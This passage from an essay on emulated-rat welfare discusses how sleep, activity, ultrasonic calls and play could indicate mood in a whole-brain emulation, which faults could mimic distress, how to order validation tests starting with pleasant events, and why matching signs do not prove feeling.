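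Programmers might fill these gaps with a schedule that puts the rat to sleep at seven every morning and wakes it at seven every evening. The rat would then sleep identically in a good mood and a bad one, so its sleep would carry no information about mood. A hand-written rule for sleep pressure is a less obvious version of the same problem. The pressure *S* after *t* hours awake might follow this equation:

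*S*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *S*₀)e^(−*t*/*τ*)

Here *S*₀ is the pressure when the rat wakes up and *τ* sets how quickly it builds. Under this rule, the rat would get sleepy at plausible times. But mood could affect its sleep pressure only by changing how long it stayed awake, because nothing else in the equation depends on the rat's state. The more useful signs of stress, such as extra REM sleep or many short bouts of sleep, would not appear unless some other part of the model produced them.

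A fault can also create a lasting state that looks like wakefulness or a mood. In Minnick and colleagues' fly model, weak input to the smell receptors made about two-thirds of the neurons in a learning center fire, and they kept firing after the input stopped. In a real fly, only 5% to 10% of these neurons respond to an odor. The researchers fixed this by weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. A similar fault could keep an emulated rat awake for days.

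If the emulation generates its own sleep, sleep would be the best candidate for tracking mood over days. As in living animals, it would show that something had changed more reliably than whether the change was good or bad. Researchers should measure sleep in simulated time, since the emulation may run faster or slower than real time. They should also log every restart, because restoring a saved state also restores the rat's sleep pressure at the time of the save.

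### Home-cage activity depends most on the designers

Distance moved depends on the simulated muscles, joints and floor, and on what there is in the cage to walk toward. Actuator gains determine how strongly a simulated muscle or motor responds to a command. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, note that modelers often have to leave these gains as free parameters because they are hard to measure. A small change in one of these gains could make a rat look energetic or listless.

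Posture can be just as artificial. Bhattasali and colleagues' neural model controls 31 of the simulated rat's 38 movable joints or joint groups. The rest stay near a default position, so those parts of the body can't droop when the rat is unwell.

The simulated world matters as much as the body. This rat can see, keep its balance, sense the position of its joints and feel contact on its paws, but it can't smell or hear and has no working whiskers. A brain used to finding its way by smell and touch might find even a well-furnished cage barren. If the rat then lay still, the cause could be the dull world, a bad mood brought on by it, or a weak simulated muscle.

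Activity is therefore more useful for detecting faults. A sudden change after a software update would be a good reason to check the update. To learn about mood, researchers could instead give the rat a choice between two simulated rooms.

### An emulated rat that is silent, rarely plays and sleeps badly

Suppose an emulated rat gives no 22 kHz calls for a week, plays much less than its donor did at the same age and wakes every few minutes. We can't safely conclude from the lack of distress calls that the rat is fine, or from the reduced play and poor sleep that it is depressed.

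| Possible explanation | What to check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood | Run two copies from the same saved state, one with more pleasant events | Play and sleep improve in that copy, with the body and interface unchanged |
| Fear that suppresses calling | Amygdala neurons that inhibit calls | They are very active while the call neurons are quiet |
| Fault in the voice | Each step from the midbrain to the sound | Activity begins normally and stops at one step |
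| Poor partner or slow feedback | Change the partner, then the timing | Play returns to the donor's level |
| Fault in the sleep model | Slow waves after long and short periods awake | Time awake makes no difference |
| False pain signal from the body | Input to the pain neurons while the rat lies still | Strong input with no visible cause |

Several explanations could be true at once. A joint that constantly presses against its limit could send a pain signal to the brain, which might disturb the rat's sleep and stop it from playing. The cause would be a software fault, but the rat could still be in a bad state.

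More observation of the same kind would not help much. Suppose low mood would produce this combination of signs 40% of the time, and a poorly designed brain-body interface would produce it 45% of the time. Seeing the signs then multiplies the odds of low mood, relative to a bad interface, by 0.40/0.45, or about 0.9, which barely changes them. Researchers need tests where the explanations predict different results.

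Researchers should start by reading activity that the computer has already stored, because this can't affect the rat. Next, they can check the voice for faults by activating the nucleus retroambiguus in a copy of the brainstem that is disconnected from the rest of the brain. If this produces a call, the vocal pathway works from that nucleus down. If it doesn't, they should look for the fault in that part of the pathway. This test would be safer than activating the brain's acetylcholine system, which they should avoid because Whitham and Miller report that doing so produces a negative emotional state along with 22 kHz calls.

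Researchers should vary the partner and the timing one at a time. They should compare copies last, because although this is the most direct test of mood, it works only if the body and interface are sound. Each pair of copies should start from the same saved state and keep the same partner, and researchers should run several pairs with different random noise. If the copy with more pleasant events plays more and sleeps better, the interface can't be the whole explanation.

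Until the keepers know the cause, they should assume that the rat may be in distress. They can save its state and pause it while they investigate, which nobody can do with a living animal.

### A validation order that starts with pleasant events

To show that a mood measure works, researchers usually make animals feel bad and look for a change in the measure. With an emulated rat, they could start with pleasant events and add harder tests only after simpler ones had worked.

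1. Record the donor before the scan, mainly during pleasant events. For bad states, rely on periods that occur anyway, such as recovery from the surgery to implant its electrodes.
2. Test parts of the model separately. A copy of the midbrain and brainstem should breathe normally and produce a plausible 50 kHz call when the right neurons become active. Without a forebrain it is probably less likely to feel anything, although nobody can be sure.
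3. Play recorded 50 kHz calls to the whole emulation. This requires hearing but no skin. In *Playback of Alarm and Appetitive Calls*, rats moved more during 50 kHz calls and spent more time near the speaker than they did with 22 kHz calls. The control sound should be noise of the same loudness, since Gloveli and colleagues found that most of the midbrain neurons they tested reacted strongly to white noise.
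4. Add gentle stroking, then playful tickling, and compare the responses with the donor's.
5. Use tickling as the treatment in an affective bias test. This requires a model that can learn, but it would provide evidence of valence that doesn't depend on calls.
6. Consider mildly unpleasant events only if an important question remains, and begin with something like a smaller treat than the rat expected. Shocks and simulated injuries should be off limits.

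Researchers should decide before each test what result counts as a pass. Minnick and colleagues did this for 15 pathways in their fly model, and only seven passed in full. In one of the failures, the escape command did not reach the jumping muscle's motor neuron until the researchers added an electrical connection missing from the wiring diagram. An emulated rat that failed to respond to tickling might have a similar gap.

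Shared standards would make it harder for a company to report only the tests its model passed. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard criteria and call for testing how an emulation behaves in a body and responds to controlled disturbances. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) recommends a minimum set of standardized tests. The paper is mainly about human skills, but a set for rodents could include responses to pleasant events.

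Researchers also need to distinguish the number of runs from the number of animals. The 20 flies in Minnick and colleagues' navigation experiment were 20 runs of a single fly's wiring, with different inputs and starting conditions. Many runs can show that a result is reliable for one donor, but researchers need more donors to learn whether it holds for other rats.

A measure that distinguishes a tickled rat from an undisturbed one may still fail to detect misery, and researchers who start with pleasant events will not find out unless they also test unpleasant ones. The donor's records of illness or recovery can partly fill this gap if the emulation later enters a similar state by accident. Mating would be a harmless way to check the 22 kHz calls, since males make them after ejaculating, but it would require an even more elaborate simulated partner than play does.

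### Matching signs do not prove feeling

Mood measures can't detect consciousness, even in living rats. The case that living rats have feelings rests partly on their brains being built much like ours, from the same kinds of cells. An emulation has no living cells, so if Mandelbaum's doubt is justified, an emulated rat could match its donor on every measure without feeling anything.

Linssen and Koene, both of Carboncopies, write that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a human brain would experience sensations. But they assume that emulation is feasible and set aside the debate about consciousness, so their paper is not evidence against Mandelbaum's view.

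Matching signs are even weaker evidence if programmers trained the model to produce them, because the model may then be a simulation rather than an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. Signs not used in training should therefore count for more, especially if they appear in new situations.

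The measures can support the claim that, if the emulated rat feels anything, it probably feels better in one condition than in another. Even this assumes that its feelings would depend on the same internal states as its donor's feelings do. But the claim is often enough to guide the rat's care under Sandberg's principle of analogy.

Failing the tests would not prove that the rat feels nothing, either. It might be in a bad state but have no voice to express it and no skin through which anyone could comfort it. Chomanski describes philosophers' worry that researchers could create suffering on a large scale and fail to stop it because they couldn't recognize it. In response, Thomas Metzinger proposes banning research on artificial consciousness outright, while John Basl favors more modest precautions. Keepers who run an emulated rat should not treat failed mood tests as permission to do whatever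 they like to it.
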